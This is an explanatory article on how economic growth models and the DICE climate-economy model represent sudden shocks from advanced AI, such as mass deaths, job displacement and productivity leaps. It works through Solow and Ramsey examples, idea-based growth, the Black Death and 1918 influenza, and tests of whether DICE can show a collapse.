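# Sudden labour losses and technology leaps from advanced AI in economic growth models

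## What do growth models and integrated assessment models assume about the path of the economy?

An economic growth model is a small set of equations that calculates the path of output over decades from the workforce, the stock of machines and buildings, and the state of technology. An integrated assessment model (IAM) links a growth model to another system, usually the climate and, in recent work, AI development. Economists built both kinds to study gradual change. Advanced AI could cause sudden change through the death of a large part of the population, a mass loss of jobs, or a leap in productivity within a few years.

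*Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (Wynne and Derr, Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, June 2025) charts both gradual and abrupt paths for the US economy. US GDP per person grew by about 1.9 percent a year from 1870 to 2024, doubling every 37 years, through two world wars and the Great Depression. The chart continues this series to 2050 in four ways. The first extends the trend. The second adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade, the low end of a range from Goldman Sachs economists, and leaves GDP per person in 2050 a few thousand dollars above the trend. The other two show a technological singularity, in which AI surpasses human intelligence and the economy changes quickly and unpredictably. In the benign version, GDP per person rises steeply because machines become able to produce everything. In the other, humans go extinct and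 GDP per person falls to zero.

Wynne and Derr call both singularity lines hypothetical, give no equations for them, and see little evidence for putting much weight on either. Richey, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, correctly objected that neither line rests on a model or a regression, though Wynne and Derr never claimed otherwise. The extinction line also cannot show GDP per person after extinction, because that figure is undefined when the population is zero. Computing these lines instead of drawing them requires a growth model, and the basic ones are simple.

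### Production, saving and balanced growth

Most growth models start from a production function, a formula for how much an economy can make with what it has. The usual one is

Y = K^a (AL)^(1−a)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is the number of workers, A is the level of technology and a is a number between zero and one, often about 0.3. Economists call this form Cobb-Douglas. Doubling capital and labour together doubles output, while doubling capital alone raises output by only 23 percent.

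In this formula, A multiplies labour. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of combined capital and labour, and is the usual stand-in for technology. Here it equals A^(1−a), so doubling A raises TFP by 62 percent. Other models use A for TFP itself. With Cobb-Douglas the two notations are mathematically equivalent, but "technology doubles" means a different change in each.

Capital wears out and investment replaces it:

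next year's K = (1 − d) × this year's K + investment

with d the share that wears out each year. What remains is to say how much people invest. Solow, in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, made the simplest choice in 1956: people always save and invest a fixed share s of output. He let the labour force grow at a constant rate n, which he took as given. Textbooks add wear and tear and a constant growth rate g for A.

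These assumptions determine the economy's whole path. Suppose people save 24 percent of output, the workforce grows by 1 percent a year, technology improves by 2 percent a year, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. The ratio of capital to output then approaches s/(n + g + d) = 0.24/0.08 = 3, meaning capital worth three years of output. If the ratio starts anywhere else, the gap closes at a rate of (1 − a)(n + g + d), or 5.6 percent a year, and halves about every twelve years. Under Cobb-Douglas, this rate is the same however wide the gap is.

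Once the ratio has settled, the economy is on a balanced growth path, where output, capital and wages per worker all grow at the same constant rate, here 2 percent. Economists like this result because it resembles the historical record. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, list the two regularities that growth theory has mostly tried to match, a roughly constant growth rate of output per person and a roughly constant share of income going to labour. They also point out that constant growth looks like a recent anomaly over a longer span of history, since growth sped up with the Industrial Revolution. Fitting a model to 150 years of American data therefore does little to test how well it handles abrupt changes in growth.

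The Ramsey model, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey, keeps the same production function and lets people choose their saving. They pick consumption in every period so as to make the discounted sum of utility (well-being from consumption) as large as possible. Their choice obeys a simple rule:

growth rate of consumption per person = (interest rate − ρ) / φ

Here ρ is the rate at which people discount future well-being, and φ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2023) sets ρ at 1 percent a year and φ at 1.5. If consumption per person grows by 2 percent a year, the interest rate must then be 4 percent.

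The important difference between the Ramsey and Solow models for sudden shocks is foresight. Savers in Solow's model put aside 24 percent of their income regardless of what they expect, while savers in Ramsey's model respond today to a leap in technology that they expect in ten years, typically by consuming some of the gain in advance. In a Ramsey model, an expected shock therefore leads to a different path than an unexpected shock of the same size.

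### Where technology comes from

In both models A grows because the modeller makes it grow. It is exogenous, meaning fed in from outside. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, sets out the main alternative, semi-endogenous growth, in which researchers produce the ideas that make up A:

growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

R is the number of researchers. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work, and a positive β means that ideas get harder to find as A rises. On a balanced growth path, A grows at a constant rate, so the numerator and denominator must grow equally fast, which implies that A grows at rate λn/β. Lasting growth in living standards therefore requires a growing number of researchers, and ultimately a growing population.

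Jones estimates from aggregate US data that β is about 3 when λ is 1. If output per person rises in proportion to A, population growth of 1 percent a year then supports long-run growth in output per person of only a third of a percent a year. US growth has been far higher because, by Jones's accounting, population growth supplied only about a fifth of it since 1950. The rest came from more schooling, better use of talent and a larger share of people doing research, none of which can increase forever. The clearest example of ideas getting harder to find is Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The pace held for decades, but by the end each doubling took 18 times the research effort it took in the early 1970s.

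The idea equation also shows why economists distinguish a level effect (a one-time change in the size of output) from a growth effect (a lasting change in its growth rate). If research effort doubles overnight and then grows at its old rate, the growth rate of A doubles at once when λ = 1. But because A is now rising faster, ideas get harder to find sooner, and growth falls back to its old rate. With β = 3, A ends up 26 percent higher than it would have been but grows no faster.

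### How easily one input replaces another

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily an economy can use one input in place of another. Formally, it is the percentage change in the ratio of capital to labour that firms use when the relative price of the two changes by 1 percent. Cobb-Douglas fixes it at exactly one. A more flexible formula lets it take other values:

Y = (½K^p + ½L^p)^(1/p), with an elasticity of 1/(1 − p)

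Start with one unit of capital, one of labour and one of output. The table gives output after two large changes.

| Elasticity of substitution | Capital rises tenfold | Labour falls by 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 2.94 | 0.29 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 4.33 | 0.43 |
| Perfect substitutes | 5.50 | 0.55 |

When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below one, the scarce input limits output. At an elasticity of 0.3, for example, output with one unit of labour could not rise above 1.35, even with unlimited capital. Output has no such limit when the elasticity is above one, and capital alone can keep it growing.

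There is reason to doubt the standard Cobb-Douglas assumption that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. They averaged 0.9, but the average fell to 0.3 after correction for publication bias and two problems of method. If the lower figure is right, Cobb-Douglas understates the harm from losing most of the workforce and overstates the gain from adding machines. Applying either figure to a 90 percent loss of labour is doubtful, because economists estimate the elasticity from much smaller changes.

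AI might also change the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. The central question for Trammell and Korinek is whether capital becomes a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) makes the case for expecting delay. People have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide what the computer should work on. Jones calls these remaining human tasks "weak links".

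### The skeleton of DICE

The best-known IAM is DICE, the climate-economy model that William Nordhaus first published around 1990. Its economic core is a Ramsey model of the whole world with a single good. Output is

Q = (1 − abatement share) × (1 − damage share) × A K^0.3 L^0.7

where A is TFP itself. In each period an imagined planner chooses how much the world consumes and how far it cuts emissions. Emissions warm the climate, and warming takes away a share of output.

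The 2023 version of the DICE model, described by Barrage and Nordhaus, takes population and total factor productivity (TFP) as given. Population starts at 7.75 billion in 2020 and approaches a limit of 10.8 billion. TFP grows by roughly 1.7 percent a year at first and by about 1 percent at the end of the century. Neither responds to anything else in the model, so both would be the same in a world that warmed by 4 °C as in one that stayed cool.

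Damages, as a share of output, equal 0.003467 times the square of warming in degrees Celsius, or 3.1 percent at 3 °C. They reduce output in the current period but do not destroy capital or kill people. They affect later periods mainly by reducing investment. With a saving rate of 24 percent, a 3.1 percent loss of output lowers investment by only about 0.7 percent of output.

The model uses five-year time steps, and earlier versions used ten-year steps. The length of the step affects results even without a shock. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) cites a finding that ten-year steps raised the optimal carbon tax by up to roughly half compared with annual steps. A crisis that begins and ends within eighteen months would appear only as a slightly worse five-year average.

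DICE contains no risk either. *Assessing the costs of historical inaction on climate change* notes that the 2013 version has perfect foresight, so the planner decides how much to save knowing all future costs and damages. To introduce a surprise, the modeller has to stop the run, change something and start it again.

### Three kinds of smoothness

People who call these models smooth may mean any of three things. They are worth keeping apart, since the remedies differ.

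The smooth inputs are the trends for population and TFP. They are the easiest to change because the modeller can simply enter different numbers. Climate researchers routinely do this using five shared scenarios, each with its own path for population and productivity. These scenarios widen the range of trends, but none of the trends includes a sudden break.

Smooth functions are built into the equations. The damage formula in DICE is a curve with no thresholds. Barrage and Nordhaus include climate tipping points in the same smooth curve, as an extra loss of 1 percent of output at 3 °C. In the journal version, Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), also titled *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, they warn that the formula is not well suited to warming above 4 °C, which is a separate issue from whether DICE can show a collapse at all. In the working paper, they concede that the Cobb-Douglas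 production function may suggest "a degree of smoothness in substitution" that is absent when an economy has only a few ways of making things.

Solow wrote in 1956 that his model economy returns steadily to balanced growth "because of the way I have drawn" the curve relating output per worker to capital per worker. He then drew another curve, with a stretch where extra capital raises output unusually strongly, and found three equilibrium levels of capital per worker. The lowest and highest are stable, but the middle one is not. An economy at the highest level recovers from a small loss of capital. A loss that pushes capital per worker below the middle level sends the economy to the lowest one, where it stays, with output growing at the old rate from a lower level. With other curves there is no balanced growth path. Recovery in the Solow model thus depends on a shape that the modeller chose,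 and a century of mild shocks would not reveal whether the real economy has a similar threshold beyond the range of those shocks.

Many modern macroeconomic models are too complicated to solve exactly, so economists approximate the solution. *Scalable Global Solution Techniques for High-Dimensional Models in Dynare* (2025) distinguishes local solutions, which approximate the model around its steady state, from global ones, which use the equilibrium conditions at many points across the range of possible states. Perturbation, the standard local method, replaces the true equations with a smooth approximation, either a straight line or a low-order curve, that fits well near the steady state.

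A straight-line approximation can be accurate for small labour losses but inaccurate for large ones. With a Cobb-Douglas production function and a labour exponent of 0.7, losing 5 percent of workers lowers output by about 3.5 percent, which matches the approximation. Losing 90 percent of workers lowers output by 80 percent, but the approximation gives 63 percent. Taking logarithms first removes this error because Cobb-Douglas is linear in logarithms, but it does not remove the error for the capital equation or for other production functions.

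Fernández-Villaverde and Levintal (2018), in *Solution methods for models with rare disasters*, used eleven methods to solve each of eight versions of a standard model in which a disaster suddenly destroys capital and lowers productivity. First-, second- and third-order perturbations were not accurate enough. Fifth-order perturbations were much more accurate but cumbersome to compute. The inaccuracy arose partly because the risk of disaster makes households more cautious, which keeps the economy away from the approximation point even when no disaster has occurred.

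Errors of this kind can be biased in one direction. *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (2026) compares a piecewise-linear solution with a fuller one in a model of a world economy splitting into blocs. The two hardly differ at moderate fragmentation, but at high fragmentation the piecewise-linear solution understates peak output losses by 15 to 35 percent. Where an economy has more than one steady state, as in Solow's redrawn diagram, a local method may miss the most important behaviour. *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025) describes an economy that occasionally falls from a good steady state into a crisis and stays there for a while, which perturbation around the steady state leaves out entirely.

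This last criticism does not apply to DICE. Modellers solve it by nonlinear optimisation over the whole path at once, which takes seconds on an ordinary computer and does not require the economy to stay near a trend. The smoothness in DICE comes from its inputs and functions.

### Where a shock can enter

The most direct way to put a sudden event into equations like these is to cut K, cut L or raise A from one period to the next, then run the model forward. The result depends on how the model updates each stock, and DICE treats the three differently. Lost capital comes back gradually through saving. A jump in TFP is permanent, because each period's value is a multiple of the one before. Population recovers by assumption. If a modeller halved it in 2025 and left the formula alone, it would grow by 15 percent over the next five years, more than three times the usual pace, and continue toward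 10.8 billion. This rebound comes from a formula fitted to United Nations projections that did not account for mass death, rather than from any economic mechanism in the model.

Whether the economy recovers from a disaster also depends on which stocks the disaster reduces. In Fernández-Villaverde and Levintal's model, a disaster lowers capital and output by the same factor. The ratio of capital to output therefore doesn't change, and the economy continues on a lower balanced growth path instead of rebuilding. If the disaster destroyed only capital, the economy in the model would recover.

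A modeller can also introduce a shock by changing a parameter, one of the fixed numbers that govern how the stocks interact. Halving the saving rate in the Solow example halves the long-run ratio of capital to output, from 3 to 1.5, and eventually leaves output per worker 26 percent below its old path but growing at the same rate. Raising the elasticity of substitution from below one to above one also changes only a single number, but it can turn steady growth into explosive growth.

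Some shocks need a new equation. Cai describes DSICE, a version of DICE that includes risk. To represent economic risk, DSICE multiplies TFP by a random factor and leaves the rest of the economy unchanged. To represent a climate tipping point, it needs two things that DICE lacks: a hazard rate (the chance per year that the event happens if it has not happened yet) that rises with temperature above a threshold, and a damage process that moves in stages and cannot be undone.

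Job losses from AI fall into this last group more often than one might expect. Solow used one symbol for the available workforce and for employment, and said that this assumes permanent full employment. DICE goes further, using L for the labour that firms employ, the population, and the people whose well-being the planner counts. It therefore has no natural way to represent displacement, in which workers lose jobs or tasks to machines but remain alive and in the labour force. Cutting L by a fifth to represent lost jobs would also remove a fifth of the population from the welfare sum and raise the average consumption of those left.

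## What happens in a standard growth model when many people die at once?

Cutting L misrepresents job losses, but it is the natural way to represent a population loss, meaning an abrupt fall in the number of living people and so of workers. Suppose that 30 percent of workers die within a few months while every machine and building survives. Set the capital exponent a to one third and keep the other numbers from the earlier Solow example: saving of 24 percent, technology growth of 2 percent, depreciation of 5 percent, and workforce growth of 1 percent, which resumes from the lower level after the deaths. Then

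output = 0.7^(2/3) = 0.79 of its former level

output per worker = 0.79 / 0.7 = 1.13 of its former level

Output falls by 21 percent. Each survivor has 43 percent more capital to work with, but output per worker rises by only 13 percent because capital has diminishing returns. Wages also rise by 13 percent, because under Cobb-Douglas workers always receive two thirds of output. The return to owners of capital, after depreciation, drops from 6.1 percent a year to 3.8 percent because each machine has fewer people to operate it.

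The surplus of capital shrinks over time because survivors save 24 percent of a smaller output, which is too little to maintain machines and buildings meant for a larger workforce. The ratio of capital to output jumps from 3 to 3.8 when the deaths occur. The gap then closes at (1 − a)(n + g + d), or 5.3 percent a year, so half of it is gone after 13 years. During those years output per worker still grows, but by about 1.6 percent a year instead of 2, until it rejoins its old trend. Total output falls further below its old path and ends 30 percent below it. In the Ramsey model, with φ at 1.5, survivors would respond to the lower return on capital by saving less, and the surplus would disappear sooner.

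If the disaster also destroys 30 percent of the capital, total output immediately falls by 30 percent. Output per worker and the return on capital do not change, so there is no adjustment afterwards. Whether survivors' income rises or falls depends on whether the disaster removes a larger share of workers or of capital. If 10 percent of workers die and 30 percent of capital is destroyed, output per worker falls by 8 percent.

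### A pay rise for the survivors

In the model, a catastrophe that kills people but spares property therefore raises the survivors' wages, and the more people die, the more wages rise. If one person out of eight billion survived, the Cobb-Douglas formula would put that person's output at 2,000 times the old average. The formula is doubtful at this extreme, and *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022) raises the same doubt about a lone Robinson Crusoe on an earth full of land and natural resources.

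The absurdity comes mostly from the elasticity of substitution. At a lower elasticity of 0.3, if capital initially earns a third of income, the lone survivor's output could be at most 19 percent above the old average. A 30 percent loss of workers still raises output per worker by 9 percent, and wages rise by 35 percent because labour has become the scarce input. The return on capital after wear and tear falls slightly below zero.

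Economists encountered this result when they studied the AIDS epidemic. Bell, Devarajan and Gersbach, in *Thinking About the Long-Run Economic Costs of AIDS*, report that studies based on the Solow model found that the disease cut total GDP growth in badly affected African countries by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points a year but raised the growth of GDP per person. Some economists then tried to overturn the second finding by assuming that the disease diverted savings into health care or made infected workers less productive, but these assumptions often made only a modest difference.

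Part of the problem is the measure, GDP per person, which can rise when people die. Suppose ten people each produce 100 and three of them die. The remaining seven produce 788 in total, or 113 each. The average rises because it no longer includes the dead, and the survivors can use the tools they left behind. Total output falls, but the fall measures only lost production, so the death of a retired person counts as no loss. To count the deaths themselves, an economist has to put a value on lives or add up well-being over everyone alive.

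### Fewer people, fewer ideas

In the Solow model, technology improves by 2 percent a year however few people remain. In the idea equation from the previous section, where A grows at the rate R^λ / A^β, losing researchers slows that growth. According to *A Quantitative Assessment of the Climate Benefits and Economic Costs* (Kuruc, Vyas and colleagues, 2023), a 1 percent change in population changes the stock of knowledge by λ/β percent in the long run. The paper sets λ to 1 and β to 3.1, based on estimates by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues of how much harder ideas have become to find. If 30 percent of researchers die and the loss is permanent, TFP ends up at 0.7^(1/3.1) ≈ 0.89 of the level it would otherwise have reached, or 11 percent lower.

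TFP growth at first falls by 30 percent, from 1.33 percent a year to 0.93 percent in the example. It then gradually returns to its old rate, so the loss is a level effect. Output per worker ends 16 percent below its old path, a larger loss than the 11 percent for TFP, because lower TFP also reduces saving and capital.

The table compares the two versions of the model under the assumption that TFP would have followed the same path in both without the deaths. All figures are percentage differences from the path without deaths.

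| Years after the deaths | Output per worker, Solow | Total output, Solow | Output per worker, fewer researchers | Total output, fewer researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +13 | −21 | +13 | −21 |
| 13 | +6 | −25 | +1 | −29 |
| 26 | +3 | −28 | −5 | −34 |
| 50 | +1 | −29 | −12 | −38 |
| Long run | 0 | −30 | −16 | −41 |

The survivors' gain is gone after about fifteen years. These figures assume that researchers die at the same rate as everyone else and that nobody replaces them. Research effort would return to its old level if the share of survivors doing research rose by 43 percent, which looks possible when researchers are a small part of the workforce, though training them would take years. If the population later grew back to its old path, the missing ideas would still be found, but later. The long-run loss of TFP also depends on β, and is 8 percent when β is 4.5, a more pessimistic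 assumption about how hard ideas are to find.

A one-time loss of people differs in an important way from a population that keeps shrinking. Jones (2022) puts a population that falls at a constant rate η into the idea equation and finds that knowledge approaches a ceiling:

final A = initial A × (1 + βg/(λη))^(1/β)

where g is the initial growth rate of A. Suppose that living standards initially grow by 1 percent a year and the population shrinks by 1 percent a year. With β at 3 and λ at 1, living standards end about 60 percent above today's and then stop rising. About half of this gain comes in the first fifty years. Jones calls this the Empty Planet result. A population that is small but constant avoids it, because it keeps producing ideas and living standards rise without limit, only more and more slowly. So a catastrophe that kills 30 percent of people delays or lowers the path of technology,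 while a permanent fall in fertility can end growth.

Capital per worker settles at a constant level if the population shrinks more slowly than capital wears out, and keeps rising if it shrinks faster. Jones dismisses the faster case because populations shrink by perhaps 1 percent a year, while capital wears out at 3 to 5 percent or more. But when many people die within a few months, the population shrinks faster than capital wears out until the deaths stop. This is why the pay rise appears in the Solow example but hardly at all in studies of low fertility.

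Kuruc and colleagues (2023) combined population and ideas in DICE, and Budolfson, Geruso and colleagues (2025) extended the work in *Is Less Really More?* They replaced the exogenous TFP path in the 2016 version of DICE with the idea equation, adjusted so that DICE's own population reproduces DICE's own growth. They also separated workers from the total population. Then they compared a world that follows United Nations projections into long-run population decline with one in which fertility never falls below replacement.

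By 2200 the stable world has about 90 percent more people than the shrinking one, a difference of over 6 billion. Its TFP is only about 3 percent higher in 2100 and a little over 10 percent higher in 2200. By the λ/β rule, 90 percent more people should eventually raise TFP by 23 percent, so only about half of the effect has appeared after 175 years. The delay comes from population as well as from ideas, because the two populations do not differ by more than 10 percent until 2080, although fertility changes at once in the stable world. In the earlier version, Kuruc and colleagues found that GDP per person, net of climate damage, was 9.7 percent higher in the stable world by 2150 and 26.7 percent higher by 2200.

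These results support the view that losing people means fewer new ideas. They provide little evidence about the effects of sudden deaths, because all the changes in them happen over generations and nobody loses a colleague, supplier or parent within a single year.

### The Black Death and the 1918 influenza

The Black Death is the closest historical match to the Solow example. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020) reviews the evidence and puts mortality at around 40 percent of Europe's population. The plague killed people but did not destroy buildings, tools, land or livestock. For a loss of that size, the Solow model with a at one third predicts an immediate 19 percent rise in output per worker.

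| Place | Real wages, 1348–1350 | GDP per person, first year or two | Rest of the century |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | −20% | −6% | Wages rose steeply, GDP per person rose less |
| Northern Italy | +87% unskilled, +27% skilled (Florence) | −1.5% | Both rose by similar amounts |
| Spain | −9% | −3.3% | Both fell |

GDP per person fell at first in England, Italy and Spain, although the model predicts a rise. Crops went unharvested and building stopped. Prices rose by 27 percent in England within two years, and governments held down pay by law. The predicted gain came later in England and Italy, but never in Spain, where land was plentiful and labour was already scarce. Broadberry (2024) finds that England's total output dropped sharply over the following century but by less than its population, as the production function implies, and that each survivor had more land and capital.

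The size of the English gain depends on the measure, because daily wages rose far more than GDP per person. One reason may be that people worked fewer days. One estimate is that the working year fell from 264 days before the plague to between 200 and 210 afterwards. It is disputed whether people chose to work less or could not find steady work. Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, in *British Economic Growth, 1270-1870*, also doubt that the recorded wages were typical. Their GDP figures, built up from what the economy produced, show a modest upward trend rather than the steep rise and fall seen in wages. Since a growth model is about output, the smaller gain in GDP per person is the better test of it.

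The timing fits the Solow model badly as well. English real wages kept rising for about a century, while in the model the gain halves every 13 years. Repeated outbreaks of plague kept the population down until about 1450, which accounts for part of the difference. Land accounts for another part, because unlike machines it does not wear out, and fewer people have more of it for as long as they remain few. Jedwab and colleagues use a formula for this effect:

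income ratio = ((1 − r) + r × (old population / new population)^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here r is the share of income that goes to land and other natural resources, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between those resources and everything else. For a 40 percent population loss to raise income per person by half, r would have to be about 75 percent if σ is 2, and about 80 percent if σ is 0.6. The resource share matters much more than the elasticity. In a modern economy with a resource share of, say, 5 percent, a 30 percent population loss would bring a lasting gain in income per person of only about 2 percent.

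In some places, incomes did not fall back even after people had recovered from the shock. In a separate paper, Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama describe one explanation, in which richer survivors bought more goods from cities, cities grew, and the higher death rates there held back the population and kept incomes up. None of this is in the Solow model, where the workforce grows at rate n regardless of income.

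The return on capital fell after the plague, as the model predicts, but the fall is at best weak support for the model. In one English series of returns on land and houses, the return stayed low into the nineteenth century, far longer than a temporary surplus of capital could explain. A larger collection of interest rates going back to 1200 shows no break in trend at the Black Death.

The 1918 influenza is a test of the model in an industrial economy, with a much smaller population loss. Robert Barro, José Ursúa and Joanna Weng estimated in 2020 that it killed about 2.1 percent of the world's people and lowered GDP per person by about 6 percent in a typical country. They controlled statistically for deaths in the First World War, though the effects of two shocks so close together are hard to distinguish. The Solow model predicts that deaths on that scale would raise GDP per person by 0.7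 percent. Illness, fear and interrupted work evidently lowered GDP per person by far more than the extra capital per survivor raised it.

The production function mispredicts the first years of both episodes. An economist can correct this by adding a temporary drop in TFP. If 40 percent of English people had died by 1349, TFP would have had to fall by about 21 percent to turn the predicted gain of 19 percent into the recorded loss of 6 percent. But this drop only measures the disruption, and predicting the disruption from a future disaster requires knowing what causes it.

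### What the equation leaves out

L counts workers as identical units, so any survivor can take over any job. Suppose instead that workers are split equally between two occupations with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. If the same 30 percent of all workers die, but all of them worked in one occupation, the effective supply of labour falls by 49 percent. Total output falls by 36 percent, and output per worker falls by 8 percent instead of rising by 13 percent. The loss would shrink as survivors retrained. A growth model can include these effects by dividing L into several kinds of labour and adding a cost of moving between them.

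Supply networks have a similar effect. A modeller can give each industry its own production function, with other industries' products among its inputs. If an industry needs ten inputs in fixed proportions and their supplies fall by 10 to 50 percent, depending on the input, the scarcest input limits it to half its previous output, even if the average shortage is 30 percent. Firms find other suppliers in time, so the elasticity should be low in the first months and higher later, but models usually use a single fixed number.

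Fewer people also make a smaller market, which supports fewer specialised trades. Some historians blame this for the weak growth of English GDP per person after the plague, when trading became more costly and the wool trade declined. City records are consistent with this explanation. According to Jedwab and colleagues, a city that lost 10 percent of its people was on average 8.7 percent smaller in 1400, but a whole region with the same death rate was 13 to 15 percent smaller, as expected if losses in one town hurt its neighbours. The simplest way to add market size to the model is to let TFP rise with the workforce. Budolfson and colleagues cite evidence that 1 percent more people eventually raises productivity by at least 0.3 percent. If that effect were immediate, it would reduce the survivors' 13 percent gain to about 1 percent.

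Age structure is the easiest omission to correct, and the DICE studies already corrected it by counting workers and consumers separately. In a population of 100 with 50 workers, if 15 workers die and nobody else does, output per worker rises by 13 percent, but output per person falls by 7 percent because fewer workers support the same number of children and retired people. A disease that kills mainly the old has the opposite effect.

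Dead parents also cannot raise their children. Bell and colleagues built a model around this, with two generations alive at a time. A child's skills as an adult depend on the surviving parents' skills, on schooling, and on how well the one adds to the other:

child's skills = transmission × schooling effect × surviving parents' combined skills + 1

If the first two terms multiply to 0.6, children with two living parents have 1.2 times the skills of one parent, plus 1, and skills grow without limit over the generations. With one living parent the multiplier is 0.6, and if every generation loses a parent, skills settle at 2.5 however high they started. After a single catastrophe, most later families have two parents again, and growth resumes from a lower level. Growth does not resume in families so poor that the children work instead of going to school. Those children reach a skill level of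 1 whatever their parents knew, and their own children may be too poor for school as well. Bell and colleagues argue that an epidemic can push a growing economy into a poverty trap in this way. They had in mind a disease that kills young adults for decades, which is more likely to cause such a trap than a single year of high mortality.

Who gains from scarce labour depends on institutions. In the Solow model, wages rise automatically with what an extra worker produces. In England, a 1349 law capped pay, which worked well during the 1350s but less well afterwards. Landowners' attempts to extract more from their tenants contributed to the revolts of 1358 in France and 1381 in England. Serfdom weakened in western Europe but not in the east, so the same scarcity of workers led to different outcomes. A modeller can add a gap between wages and what workers produce, but whether that gap widens or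 closes after a disaster depends on politics, and both happened in the fourteenth century.

Finally, the model omits a minimum viable scale. In its idea equation, knowledge never shrinks. Jones recounts evidence, collected by the economist Michael Kremer, that knowledge can be lost: over thousands of years the isolated people of Tasmania lost technologies, and the small population of nearby Flinders Island died out. The equation can allow for such losses if a rate of forgetting is subtracted from it. If new ideas add 2 percent a year to knowledge and forgetting removes 0.5 percent, then losing more than three quarters of the population makes knowledge decline until it reaches a level that the survivors can maintain. An outright collapse requires a further assumption, such as a population below which a chip factory or a vaccine supply cannot run at all. Kremer thought the island cases had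 limited importance for the world as a whole. That is reasonable if the world loses 30 percent of its people and keeps trading, but less so if the survivors end up in small groups with no contact between them.

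## Can a climate-economy model such as DICE show an economic collapse?

DICE can show an economic collapse if the term includes long but temporary declines. If damages are severe enough, consumption per person falls far below today's level and stays there for a long time. In the standard version, growth eventually resumes unless damages take all of output, in which case the equations have no solution. Researchers found this by raising the damages from warming, but the reasons lie mostly in the model's economic core, so they also matter for a sudden loss of people.

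### Why growth resumes

Because damages in DICE only reduce current output, they affect later years mainly through lower investment. If damages take half of output every year, forever, capital shrinks because people save out of a smaller income, and output settles at 0.5^(1/0.7), or 37 percent, of its undamaged path. This is an enormous loss, but it lowers the level of output without changing its long-run growth rate. If TFP keeps growing by 1.4 percent a year, which raises output per worker by 2 percent a year, the loss amounts to about 50 years of growth. Damages of 90 percent every year amount to about 165 years of lost growth, and damages of 99 percent to about 330.

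Living standards fall only while damages rise faster than technology improves. With the same TFP growth, damages would have to rise from 3 to 50 percent of output in less than about 47 years for people to end up poorer than they started.

Two other features protect the economy from collapse. Damages do not destroy capital, so capital can never shrink faster than it wears out. Population follows its projected path even if consumption falls below what people need to survive.

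### How steep the damages have to be

Ackerman, Stanton and Bueno (2010), in *Fat tails, exponents, extreme uncertainty*, asked what it would take for DICE to forecast a catastrophe. They varied two numbers in the 2007 version. One was climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, which DICE sets at 3 °C. The other was the exponent N in the damage formula

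damage share = aT^N / (1 + aT^N)

where T is warming in degrees Celsius, a is 0.002838 and DICE sets N at 2. They also removed a ceiling on temperature and a floor under the capital stock, which would have ruled out extreme results.

The two middle columns of the table follow from the formula. The last column gives the results of their runs without new climate policy, for climate sensitivities between 3 and 10 °C.

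| Exponent N | Warming that halves output | Loss at 2.5 °C | Does consumption per person fall below its starting level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 °C | 1.7% | No |
| 3 | 7.1 °C | 4.2% | No |
| 4 | 4.3 °C | 10% | In the upper part of the range |
| 5 | 3.2 °C | 22% | Throughout the range |

A catastrophe requires both a high climate sensitivity and damages that rise steeply with temperature. With the damage exponent N at 2 or 3, people do not end up poorer than they were at the start, even with a climate sensitivity close to 10 °C, which Ackerman and colleagues place at the 99th percentile.

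The results therefore depend almost entirely on N, for which there is hardly any evidence. Ackerman and colleagues call their own probabilities for it "arbitrary" and "fact-free". Their method also makes high exponents more extreme than they look. Because a stays the same, all the curves nearly agree at 1 °C and separate above that, so an exponent of 5 implies losing more than a fifth of output at 2.5 °C. The economist Martin Weitzman proposed a curve that avoids this by staying close to the DICE curve at low temperatures and reaching a 50 percent loss at 6 °C.

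Ackerman and colleagues also drew up to 500,000 random pairs of the two numbers. The lowest consumption per person in each run averaged $6,610, only slightly below the $6,620 with the standard settings, because disastrous pairs are rare. Such an average is therefore very weak evidence of whether the model can produce a collapse.

### A world with one dollar of capital

Cooke (2012), in *Model Uncertainty in Economic Impacts of Climate Change*, tested the capital equation on its own. He switched off warming, froze population and TFP at their starting values and set saving at 20 percent of output. He then compared a world that starts with one dollar of capital with one that starts with ten times the actual capital stock. After 60 years the two capital stocks are practically the same, at about 98 and 110 percent of a common long-run level.

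With these numbers, 6.5 billion people who share one dollar of capital produce about $3 billion in the first year. They invest a fifth of their output each year, and by the fifth year they produce about $20 trillion, more than a third of actual world output at the time.

Cooke concludes that the basic dynamics of DICE are implausible over such periods. But the recovery is fast mainly because of the Cobb-Douglas production function, which makes an extra dollar of capital almost infinitely productive when there is hardly any. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is instead 0.3, and the function is fitted to the same actual economy, output can never exceed 68 cents a year per dollar of capital. After accounting for saving and depreciation, capital grows by at most 3.6 percent a year, and the one-dollar world needs about 900 years to recover. If people saved only 14 percent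 of output, it would never recover. Even a very simple growth model can therefore show a permanent collapse when technology does not improve. The test also leaves the population and its knowledge intact, so it has little bearing on a disaster that kills people.

Cooke then applied 20 °C of warming to the frozen economy, enough to make life as we know it impossible, and reported that 47 percent of the capital stock would remain. But 47 percent is the share of output left before investment adjusts. In the long run, the equations leave 34 percent of the capital stock, which is hardly more believable.

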